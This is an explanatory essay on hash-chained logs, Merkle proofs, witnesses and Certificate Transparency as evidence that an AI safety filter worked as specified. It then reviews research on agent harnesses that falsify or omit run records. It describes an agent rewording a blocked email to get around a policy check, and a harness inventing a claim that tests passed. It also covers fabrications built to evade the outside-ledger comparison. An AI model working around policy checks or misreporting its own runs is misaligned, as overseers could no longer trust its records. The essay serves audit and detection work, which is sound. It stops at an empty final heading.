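# Tamper-evident logs and quarterly outside audits as evidence that a safety control worked as specified

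## What a log chain is, and what a claim of correct enforcement contains

A tamper-evident log is a record of events that lets anyone who checks it tell whether somebody changed it afterwards. The operator of an AI model can keep such a log, and have an outside party audit it at intervals, to support its statements about a safety control. For example, a filter between users and the model might score each request from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to seek forbidden help. The filter must block every request that scores at or above a threshold, here 0.80. This makes it an *enforcement mechanism*, a control that must act when a stated condition holds. A statement by the operator that the filter acted as specified on all requests from January to March is an *enforcement claim*.

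Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. It calls for four things to be fixed before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our filter keeps the model safe" specifies none of these. The claim "From 1 January to 31 March the filter, under policy version 3, blocked every request to the public interface that scored 0.80 or more" specifies the first two, but the operator and the auditor must still agree on the records and the rule.

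### The five parts of an enforcement claim

Even that careful sentence bundles several statements, any one of which can be false while the rest are true.

1. *The approved version was in force.* An engineer who raises the threshold to 0.95 for a load test and forgets to lower it leaves behind a filter that runs without fault on the wrong rule.
2. *Every request passed through the filter.* A new interface for bulk jobs might lead straight to the model.
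3. *The filter decided as specified.* Code that blocks scores above 0.80, instead of at or above it, lets a request with exactly 0.80 through. A scoring program that times out and returns zero lets anything through.
4. *The decision took effect.* The filter may return "block" while the application around it, still in a monitoring mode, delivers the model's answer anyway.
5. *The record shows all of this.* For each request the log needs the policy version, the score, the decision and what then happened. A log of blocked requests alone leaves out the ones that matter most, those that the filter wrongly let through.

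A claim of correct enforcement doesn't cover whether 0.80 was a sensible threshold or whether the scores track real danger. If a user rewords a dangerous request until it scores 0.60, the system will answer it, and the claim will still be true of that request. An auditor can compare a recorded score with a threshold, but rules about meaning are much harder to check from records. Zhao and colleagues give "discloses no identifying information" as an example of a rule that can't be checked this way. An operator can therefore make its claim easier to check by stating it in terms of scores, but it will then be claiming less.

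### A chain of three entries

A log chain rests on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two different inputs that give the same value. A function that meets this standard can later stop meeting it. The essay *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) recalls that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995 and that researchers broke it in 2017; its successor SHA-256 is the usual choice now.

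Each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash. The formula is C<sub>i</sub> = H(C<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ X<sub>i</sub>), where X<sub>i</sub> is the entry, C<sub>i</sub> is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the two pieces are joined end to end. SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function. Each entry is a number made up of the score in hundredths followed by a final digit, 1 for blocked or 0 for allowed. To get its hash, we multiply the previous hash by 37, add the entry's number, and take the remainder after dividing by 997. For the first entry, we use 1 as the previous hash.

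Three requests arrive. The first scores 0.12 and the filter allows it, so its number is 120 and its hash is 37 × 1 + 120 = 157. The second scores 0.91, but a fault in the filter lets it through too. Its number is 910, and 37 × 157 + 910 = 6,719, which leaves a remainder of 737 as its hash. The third scores 0.40 and the filter allows it. Its number is 400, and 37 × 737 + 400 = 27,669, which leaves a remainder of 750 as its hash.

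Some weeks later, someone with access to the log changes the last digit of the middle entry from 0 to 1, so that the entry now shows a block.

| Entry | Content | Number | Hash as first written | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12, allowed | 120 | 157 | 157 |
| 2 | 0.91, allowed; edited to "blocked" | 910; edited to 911 | 737 | 738 |
| 3 | 0.40, allowed | 400 | 750 | 787 |

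An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 738 where the log has 737. If the editor has changed that hash too, the third hash no longer matches, and in a log of a million entries every hash after the edit would be wrong. The toy function would be useless in practice, because an entry of 1907 gives the same hash as 910. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a working version of this design that uses SHA-256. The paper's proposed architecture includes an event type for recording when a guardrail is triggered, and its checking program recomputes the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

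### Two changes that leave a valid chain

Recomputing the hashes catches someone who edits an entry without updating the hashes, but it misses two other kinds of tampering. The first is deleting entries from the end. If someone removes the second and third entries, the one that remains still has the correct hash, 157. Every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so nothing in the shortened log shows that entries are missing. The second takes slightly more work. Someone edits the middle entry, then replaces the hashes 737 and 750 with 738 and 787, which produces exactly the chain the log would have held if the filter had blocked the request.

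Both changes can be detected if somebody recorded the log's length and last hash beforehand. Such a record, signed by the operator, is a *checkpoint*. Here it would read "three entries, last hash 750". A log of one entry is too short to match it, and the rewritten log doesn't match because its last hash is 787. The signature keeps the operator from later denying the record. A checkpoint protects only the entries that were in the log when it was made. If the latest one had read "one entry, last hash 157", the change to the second entry would have gone undetected.

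The note also has to be kept by someone else, because a person who can rewrite the log can usually rewrite a checkpoint stored next to it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for anchoring the records of AI agents in a blockchain, makes the general point that one still has to trust the operator if an append-only log runs inside the operator's own domain. Ojewale and colleagues overstate what the chain alone can show when they write that replaying it confirms that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail. Replaying it can rule out a cut at the end or a complete rewrite only if there is an outside anchor, which is optional in their design.

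Haber and Stornetta invented the linked record in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They modeled it on the laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, and had a time-stamping service put information from each certificate into the next. They noted that an attacker could still make a fake chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger". According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used the idea since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*, so anyone who keeps old copies has a checkpoint. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) added trees of hashes so that records took less storage and less work to check. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered a machine that is trustworthy until an attacker captures it, and protected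 the entries written before the capture. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, dropped the assumption that the log starts out in honest hands. Outsiders must be able to verify their log even if the party that keeps it is dishonest from the first entry, which is closer to the position of an auditor facing an AI company.

### Merkle trees and their two proofs

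A plain chain is slow to check because an auditor needs everything between an entry and a checkpoint to connect the two. Crosby and Wallach report that, for a log of 80 million events, proving that one randomly chosen event is in the log takes 800 megabytes of data with a chain and 3 kilobytes with a tree.

In the tree, which Ralph Merkle described in his 1979 thesis, each entry is first hashed by itself. These hashes are then hashed in pairs, and the results are hashed in pairs again, until one value remains. This value, the *root*, takes the place of the last hash in the checkpoint. Since every entry feeds into the root, a change to any entry changes the root.

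*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* works through a log of 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15. Suppose an auditor holds the root hash and wants to check whether a certain block decision is entry 9. The operator sends four hashes: one for entry 8, one for entries 10 and 11, one for entries 12 to 15, and one for entries 0 to 7. The auditor hashes the decision, combines the result with the four hashes in that order, each on its proper side, and compares the outcome with the root. If they match, the decision is entry 9. This is an *inclusion proof*. It grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20.

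A *consistency proof* connects two checkpoints. In the essay's second example, the log has grown from 7 entries to 13, and the auditor holds both roots. The operator supplies six hashes, which cover entries 0–3, 4–5, 6, 7, 8–11 and 12. The auditor can compute the old root from the first three hashes and the new root from all six. If both match the roots the auditor holds, the first seven entries are the same in both logs and the operator has only added to the end. An auditor who kept December's checkpoint can therefore connect it to March's without reading the log. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses the same two proofs at a far larger scale.

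Neither proof shows whether the filter let through any request that scored 0.80 or more, which is probably the first thing a customer would ask. Ruling that out requires a proof of absence, which Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter (2015), in *Verifiable Data Structures*, rate as "impractical" for a plain log because the reader has to go through all of it. Crosby and Wallach avoid a full read by storing at each point in the tree a summary of what lies below it, such as the largest value, and including the summaries in the hashes. In their example, they use this to find every bank transaction above a given sum. For the filter, each entry could carry its score if the filter allowed the request and zero if it blocked it. A largest value below 0.80 at the root would then mean that the log contains no such failure. Auditors would still have to check enough branches to catch an operator who records a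 false maximum in the tree, and the result would cover only logged requests.

### Witnesses

An operator could also keep two logs, showing its own engineers the chain that ends in 750 and the auditor the one that ends in 787. Each log passes every check by itself. The deception is hard to keep up because everyone who has seen one version will ask for proof that later versions extend it, and the operator must keep the two groups apart permanently. If a reader from each group compares checkpoints, they will find that the operator signed two different hashes for a log of three entries, which exposes the deception.

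A *witness*, an outside party that keeps or countersigns checkpoints, makes that comparison routine. In the stricter arrangement, it signs a new checkpoint only after receiving a consistency proof from the last one it saw. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these countersignatures, includes a short sample with the log's name, its length (20,852,163 entries), its root, and the signatures of the log and the witness. A single witness can vouch only for the checkpoints it has received, and it has nothing to compare the first one it signs with. The specification therefore lets users require signatures from several witnesses.

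### Why "tamper-evident" and not "immutable"

These logs are tamper-evident, although people who build them often inaccurately call them immutable. Ojewale and colleagues list "immutability" among the properties of an audit trail but define it as being tamper-evident or read-only, and *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* uses both "tamper-evident" and "immutable" for the same log. Whoever controls the disk can overwrite or erase the log, and no arrangement of hashes can prevent that. Schneier and Kelsey write in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that cryptography cannot prevent deletion, and that anyone who needs to prevent it must use write-once hardware or a paper printout. Detecting a change also does not recover the old entry. The checkpoint with 750 proves that a log ending in 787 is not the original, but the auditor may never learn what the original contained.

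Under Crosby and Wallach's definition, a log stops being tamper-evident as soon as its keeper knows that nobody will check a given checkpoint, because the keeper can then change whatever that checkpoint covers. They want every checkpoint to have some chance of being audited. The outside audit is therefore part of what makes the log tamper-evident, and an operator gains very little from a perfect hash chain that nobody else checks.

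### What auditors distinguish

Auditors separate the *design* of a control from its *operating effectiveness*. A control is well designed if it would do its job when run as described, and it operated effectively if it did run that way throughout the period. For the filter, the written policy, the threshold setting and the network layout are evidence of design. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the limits of such evidence with a firm that claims a person approved every external email its AI agent sent in March. The auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. They judge the claim "undecidable" because the configuration contains no record of the emails.

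A test on one date has a similar limit. An auditor who sends a forbidden request on 31 March and sees the filter block it learns only that the filter worked for that request, on that route, on that day. The filter may have been off for a week in February. A log appears to cover the whole quarter, but the operator supplies its dates. Haber and Stornetta noted that if time can pass between making a document and stamping it, the stamp shows only that the document existed when it was stamped. A checkpoint handed over on 31 March therefore shows that the quarter's entries existed on that date, but the operator could have written them all the night before. Daily checkpoints would reduce the window for backdating entries to a day. Schneier and Kelsey leave the interval to the system's designer, saying that the logging machine should send its entries to a trusted machine more often if attackers are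 expected to capture it more often.

The most important distinction in what follows is between *integrity* and *completeness*. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and it is complete if it contains every event that belongs in it. If the faulty decision on the second of the three requests never reached the log, the chain has two entries, with the hashes 157 and 227. That evening's checkpoint reads "two entries, last hash 227", the witness signs it, and every later check succeeds. Crosby and Wallach's guarantees also apply only once an event reaches the log. They depend on the submitting program working correctly, and Crosby and Wallach concede in the slides for their talk that the method cannot keep junk out of the log. Here the operator runs both the filter and the log, so the party under audit is the one trusted to submit events correctly.

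Zhao and colleagues give a short proof of this by comparing two quarters. In the first, the claim is true. The second is the same except for one extra request that the filter wrongly allowed and the operator did not log. The entries, signatures and checkpoints are identical in both, so an auditor who reads only these records must reach the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second quarter, so a sound method can never return it. The proof assumes that an unlogged violation is always possible and leaves no trace in any independent record the auditor reads, which is reasonable for a filter whose only records are the operator's own. Refuting the claim is much easier, because the operator's own entry "0.91, allowed" is enough once it is authenticated.

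Financial auditors face the same problem with company accounts. They distinguish *occurrence* (the recorded sales took place) from *completeness* (all sales were recorded), and they test completeness by starting from a source outside the books. For an AI system, this source is a *second writer*, a party or component outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. In Zhao and colleagues' constructed case, the agent's log is signed and chained and verifies without error, but it lists three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. For the filter, a cloud provider could be the second writer by counting the requests that reach the model, provided that the operator cannot edit the count and no request can reach the model uncounted.

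## Certificate Transparency: public append-only logs checked by outsiders

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate is a signed file that links a cryptographic key to a domain name or IP address, and a browser uses it to check that it has reached the right site. Organizations called certificate authorities issue certificates and must first check that the applicant controls the name or address. If an authority that a browser trusts doesn't check properly, an attacker may be able to pose as somebody else's site to everyone who uses that browser. The logs can't prevent this, but they let the rightful owner find out.

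Certificate Transparency was a response to a 2011 break-in at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar, when hackers used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) set out the first standard, RFC 6962. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) formally replaced it with RFC 9162, but RFC 6962 logs stayed in use for years. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt did not plan to shut down its own until 28 February 2026, and it moved to the Static CT API rather than RFC 9162, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025).

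### How a certificate gets into a log

An authority usually starts with a *precertificate*, which has the same content as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. This avoids a deadlock that Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes: the certificate needs a promise from the log, but the log can't issue one for a certificate it hasn't received. Under the 2013 standard, wrongly issuing a precertificate counts as wrongly issuing the certificate.

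The log checks that the signatures lead back to an authority on its list, and immediately returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the Maximum Merge Delay. It does not check whether the domain's owner asked for the certificate, but it must keep the whole chain of signatures so that the responsible authority can be held accountable.

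The certificate authority puts the log's promise into the final certificate, where the browser looks for it. Periodically, the log adds its new entries to a Merkle tree and signs the new root. Outside parties called monitors download the entries, recompute the root and search for the names they watch. Log operators may not set conditions on who reads the data. A domain owner who finds an unexpected certificate can report it to the authority, but the standard by Laurie and colleagues doesn't cover what happens next.

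An inclusion proof in a log of a billion entries takes 30 hashes, because a tree with 30 levels has room for 2<sup>30</sup> (about 1.07 billion) entries. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes. Sending the hash of every entry instead would take 32 gigabytes. Newer logs publish their hashes in fixed blocks, called tiles, and readers assemble the proofs themselves. The downloads are larger, but a complete tile never changes, so any web cache can store it. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* estimates that one proof in a log of 100 million entries requires downloading about 24 kilobytes of tiles.

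Browsers have generally relied on a log's signed promise to include a certificate, without requiring proof of inclusion. According to the same essay, Chrome checks that certain certificates are in a log. But a year later, Stark and Thompson (2020) wrote in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* that Chrome checked only the signature on the promise, and they proposed an opt-in way to check whether logs had included the certificates as promised. Valsorda (2025), in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, still lists this reliance on promises as a difference between Certificate Transparency and newer kinds of log.

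Logs sometimes break their promises to add certificates, mostly by accident. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, who runs the log-monitoring service Cert Spotter, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six of the fatal cases, the log never added a certificate it had promised to add, and in five milder cases it added certificates too late. Ayer blames most of these 11 failures on logs that sign promises faster than they can update the tree and sometimes lose a certificate in between. He recommends that a log sign and store the new checkpoint before it gives out the promise.

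### Why leaving a certificate out has a cost

An operator loses nothing by leaving a faulty filter decision out of its own log. A certificate authority that leaves out a certificate ends up with one that most browsers refuse, because the 2013 standard requires them to reject any certificate without a valid promise to log it. An attacker who has obtained a certificate for somebody else's site therefore needs such a promise for it to work in those browsers, and the certificate should then soon appear in a public log where the site's owner can find it.

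Google could not simply announce this rule, because Chrome would have become useless to many people if it had stopped working with a large share of websites, according to Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security. The threat to reject unlogged certificates was credible only once very few sites used them, so Google made technical compromises to get certificate authorities to take part.

The pressure to log certificates comes only from software that requires the promise, and many programs other than browsers do not. DigiCert, a certificate authority, has logged all its publicly trusted certificates since 1 June 2026, including test certificates, and customers can no longer opt out. It made the change because Chrome's rules now require authorities to log every certificate, even those never used with a browser. No browser checks those certificates for a promise, so complete logging of them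 again depends on the authority following Chrome's rules.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at the IP address 1.1.1.1 to look up the addresses of websites. Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. The first became valid on 18 February 2024 and the last on 26 August 2025. The first public report in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate became valid and six days after the last. The certificates may have been in the logs for slightly longer or shorter than this, because Cloudflare gives the dates they became valid but not the times they were logged.

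Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve, five within 33 minutes and four after roughly three to six weeks. The remaining three were still valid when the report appeared. The oldest of these dated from 24 May, so whoever held its key had been able to use the certificate for 99 days.

Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice, because it runs its own logs and a monitor that warns customers about certificates for their domains. It gives three reasons for missing these certificates. The monitor did not send alerts for IP addresses. Cloudflare also lacked adequate filters, and it obtains too many legitimate certificates for its staff to review by hand. Because of this noise, it had not turned on alerts for all of its own domains. Staff then misjudged two reports sent through the company's vulnerability program and reacted only when a third reached a public mailing list on 3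 September. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it concedes that it probably would not see interception on the path between a user and its servers. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, while those of Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not. Fina said it had meant the certificates for internal tests and had entered the wrong address. It also said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

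The entries were in public logs the whole time, so the record didn't fail. The case fits Valsorda's remark that such logs are "useless without monitoring". But the record existed partly by luck. Most programs that connect to a service like 1.1.1.1 don't require a log's promise to include the certificate, so the certificates would have worked in those that trusted Fina even if Fina hadn't logged them. Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". It searched the logs for other unauthorized certificates for its names and found none, but that search could only find logged certificates.

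### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

DigiCert's log Yeti 2022 failed because of a single wrong bit. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alarm because the root it had computed from the first 65,569,149 entries differed from the root DigiCert had signed for that length.

Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. The log still returned a certificate for that position, but the certificate's hash was not in the tree. Ayer flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn. Flipping the lowest bit of the first byte produced a hash that was in the tree and led to the signed root. A hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably changed the bit before DigiCert signed the checkpoint. The near match is good evidence of an accident, because swapping in another certificate would have changed about half of the hash's 256 bits.

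DigiCert could not repair the entry. Keeping the signed root would have required a certificate whose hash was exactly the faulty value, and nobody knows how to find one. Correcting the hash would have required signing a second root for the same 65,569,149 entries, which would break DigiCert's promise never to change what the log has published. In a message to the mailing list, Andrew Ayer contrasted this with an earlier fault in a log called Nimbus 2018, whose operator was able to make the entries it served match the root it had signed. He added that nobody could now audit the log for the affected certificate, since a check would look for the correct hash and not find it.

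O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July and stressed that there was no evidence of a mistake by DigiCert. Promises dated before then still counted if the certificate also had one from a log that Chrome had not retired. Chrome and Apple already required promises from two to five logs, depending on the certificate's lifetime, so the failure of one log could not disable a website. This arrangement has since proved useful, as Chrome retired two more Yeti logs in 2022 after database failures (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*) and another in 2025.

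An append-only log also makes honest errors permanent. Certificate Transparency can be this strict because it can rely on other logs if one fails.

### Split views and how far witnesses have come

If DigiCert had signed a second root, outsiders would have had trouble distinguishing the repair from a *split view*, in which a log's operator shows different histories to different readers. A dishonest operator could show some users a tree containing a false certificate for a bank and show the bank's monitor a tree without it. Comparing the signed roots exposes the deception, as it does with the two versions of the filter's log that ended in 750 and 787, but someone has to collect the roots from both groups, and a browser that accepts a log's promise without proof has no root to contribute.

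Four of the fatal failures in Ayer's count involved logs with inconsistent checkpoints, and he attributes all four to mistakes. In 2016 an operator used the same key for a test log, and in 2017 another made an error while recovering a database. In 2020 an operator connected a test log to its production data store and ruined two logs. Someone who saw only the conflicting signatures could not have ruled out an attack.

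Witnesses are meant to catch such conflicts as they arise. They do not read the entries, so they would countersign a log full of false certificates as long as entries were only added. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness can show that a log is append-only, but that ruling out a split view requires several witnesses and a rule on how many must sign.

Suppose readers require signatures from 8 of 15 witnesses. Two conflicting checkpoints would need 16 signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. If readers required only 7, each checkpoint could get enough signatures without any witness signing both. If they required 12, at least 9 witnesses would have to sign both.

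This calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent, and so far few of them are. Transparency.dev reports that custodians hold 15 small hardware witnesses, but that all of them depend on the reputation of one Google team, TrustFabric. In 2026 that team was running witnesses for development and staging (the last trial stage before full service) and still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a log operator in the same position, with no launch date for its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another trial service, which shares a machine with the company's own production logs. Anyone can already have a log countersigned by these witnesses, but their operators offer them on a best-effort basis or warn of bugs.

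Newer log designs build the countersignature in. Sigsum puts witness signatures into the proof of logging instead of relying on bare promises. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), still a draft, proposes something similar for the web. The authority would first enter the certificate in its own log and then have outside parties countersign the log. The certificate would contain an inclusion proof and the countersignatures, so browsers would check the log entry itself. Much of the motivation is to save space. With one of the signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers, the signature on a certificate and two log promises would take up 7,260 bytes, compared with 960 bytes for an inclusion proof for a billion entries.

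### What a private safety log lacks

An AI company could use the same software to log its filter's decisions, and the proofs would be just as strong. But no equivalent of the browser would reject an answer whose log entry is missing, and users who receive a forbidden answer often wanted it. To create the same pressure to log, a component outside the company's control would have to hold back each answer until the log had accepted the filter's decision.

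A private log also has fewer people keeping copies. Monitors of public logs routinely collect old roots, but the operator of a private log has to arrange for an outsider to keep its checkpoints. If the operator has only one log, a fault like the one in Yeti 2022 would leave the auditor with a mismatch and no second log to consult.

The most important difference is probably who reads the entries. A domain owner knows which certificates they ordered and has a reason to look for others. The requests in a filter's log are private, so the only outsider who reads them may be a quarterly auditor. An auditor on that schedule would have visited about six times during the 561 days in which the 1.1.1.1 certificates went unreported. They would have missed the certificates every time if their search had left out IP addresses, as Cloudflare's did.

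## AI agents that write their own run records

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands or send emails, and chooses its next step based on the results. A program called a *harness* passes the model's requests to these tools, returns the output, and usually writes the only record of the run. An auditor who arrives weeks later then has to rely on a record written by the program being audited.

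### Tampering with a finished log

Hash chains and similar methods catch changes to a finished log. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) simulated an agent taking 10,000 actions and recorded them with increasing levels of protection. They then tampered with the log at ten positions, eight spread through the interior and two at the end. At each position they edited an entry, deleted it, swapped it with a neighbor, or created a fork, a second history that departs from the first at that point.

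| Tampering | No protection | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Trees and outside anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, because no later entry stored its hash. The Merkle trees detected these changes too, because the recorder sealed each batch of 100 entries under a root, including the last batch. Neither method could reveal a fork, since each branch is internally consistent. Detecting a fork required a comparison with roots that the recorder had published on a blockchain.

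The edits in this test were mild. A plain chain caught nine out of ten of them, which is possible only if the attacker left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who also recomputed those hashes would have gone undetected, like the editor who replaced 737 and 750 with 738 and 787. Neither speed nor price is an obstacle to using the stronger versions. The full system added about 48 microseconds to a typical entry, and anchoring 100,000 entries is projected to cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network.

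Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal. If an action bypasses the recorder, or the recorder drops an event before sealing the batch, nothing in the log reveals the omission.

### Records that are false from the start

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness writes a false record. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a widely used coding tool, and then modified aider's code. In 14 runs, the modified tool left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model never produced, with the claim that the agent had rerun the tests and that all of them passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as designed, because it protects whatever the harness writes.

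Records can also be incomplete without any interference. SWE-agent, an academic research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but its saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the released version 28 times with the model GPT-5.5, and 19 of the records lacked tool calls that the model had made, with 37 of 412 calls missing in total. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of them because they came in the same reply as other calls and 14 because they contained an argument it doesn't accept. The other two remained unexplained.

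SWE-agent enforced its own rule correctly in these cases but left no record of it. A missing record like this could matter a great deal for a safety control. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewords an email after a policy check blocks it, then gets a person's approval. If the record shows only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy throughout or worked around it.

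Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. They counted 4 misleading SWE-agent records in 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. An operator could therefore make its records less complete by switching models, without changing the logging code.

The same study examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by their own software, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found no framework with an independently checkable record. People rechecked a sample of the study's other verdicts, but none of the verdicts about these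 records. The survey also covers only frameworks with public source code, so private logging inside AI companies may be better.

The grade a sealed record receives depends on the scale. Nian and colleagues grade record integrity in four steps: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. If aider had signed its 28 false records, they would have received the top grade. Dai and colleagues use five levels, and a hash chain that the software computes over its own record reaches only the second-lowest. The third level requires someone to keep a record outside that software and reconcile the two. Fourteen of the 16 frameworks were at the lowest level and two were at the second.

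### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record. They had five harnesses carry out 14 programming tasks and took 115 of the resulting records. They then copied each record and deleted, rewrote or invented one message in the copy. Three language models and a panel of 20 people judged the records one at a time, without seeing the other version. The panel's verdict on each record was the majority view of three of its members.

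| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it rejected two in five clean records. Even Claude Sonnet 5, which had the fewest false alarms, would be of limited use where tampering is rare. If an auditor gave it 1,000 records, ten of them altered, at these rates it would flag about five of the ten and about 51 of the 990 clean ones, so roughly ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

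These rates apply to careful tampering. The researchers revised their alteration script five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could pick out the altered copy only 57.5% of the time when shown both versions side by side. Cruder changes would probably be easier to notice.

The models had similar trouble with records that were false from the start. The researchers asked two of them whether aider's records were faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither model could tell an omission from an honest record. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with the invented paragraph, rejecting all 14 of those records, but DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 11 of the 14, the same number as for honest records. The invented paragraph reported a test run for which the record showed no output,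 whereas a missing reply left nothing suspicious in the record.

From the run records, the models correctly named the programming fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of cases, compared with 17% or less from the final code alone. But they overstated the strength of their evidence. Gemini described 96% of the passages it cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check put the share at 41%. An auditor who asks a model to summarize a run may well get a correct summary, along with unjustified confidence that the record proves it.

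### Comparing two accounts of the same run

*Hearsay* supplements the agent's own run record with a second one that the harness can't edit. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings to do its work, so the researchers placed a recorder at each of these two points. One logs every message to and from the model, and the other logs every program started and every file changed.

A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record to find messages the record omits and text it invents or rewrites. In one SWE-agent run, the ledger held four messages, including the refused reply and the refusal, but the record held only the last two of the four. The comparison also exposed aider's false closing paragraph, because the ledger contained the model's real reply and nothing after it. It caught all 28 of aider's false records.

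Each record format needs a short rule for splitting it into messages, and some need a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds. These exemptions complicate the results. Dai and colleagues tested the method on unseen records, one at a time, as an auditor would. For a further set of runs with GPT-5.5, they set every rule and exemption before any record existed.

| | Unseen records | Runs with all rules fixed beforehand |
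|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Rewrites found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Inventions found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
| Clean records wrongly flagged | 1 of 115 | 0 of 84 |

The single false alarm among the 115 clean records understates the method's false alarm rate, because the researchers added some of the exemptions after reading some of these records. With only the exemptions chosen in advance, the method flagged 37 of the 115. The result of 0 out of 84 doesn't have this problem, although with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. That result also counts only false signs of invention or rewriting. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 records, all for tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped.

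To rule out that the method passed clean records only because it was too lenient, the researchers compared 199 of them with the ledger of a different run, and the method flagged every one. They later tested the method on two more harnesses under the same fixed rules. There, it flagged none of 56 clean records and found 52 of 56 alterations, though five of those finds depend on a correction the researchers made to the scoring afterwards.

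They also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A stricter version, which lets most sentences count only once, stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

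The model readers did not identify the fault more often when they had the ledger. The gain came from the mechanical comparison, which does not depend on anyone noticing something odd.

### What the outside ledger cannot see

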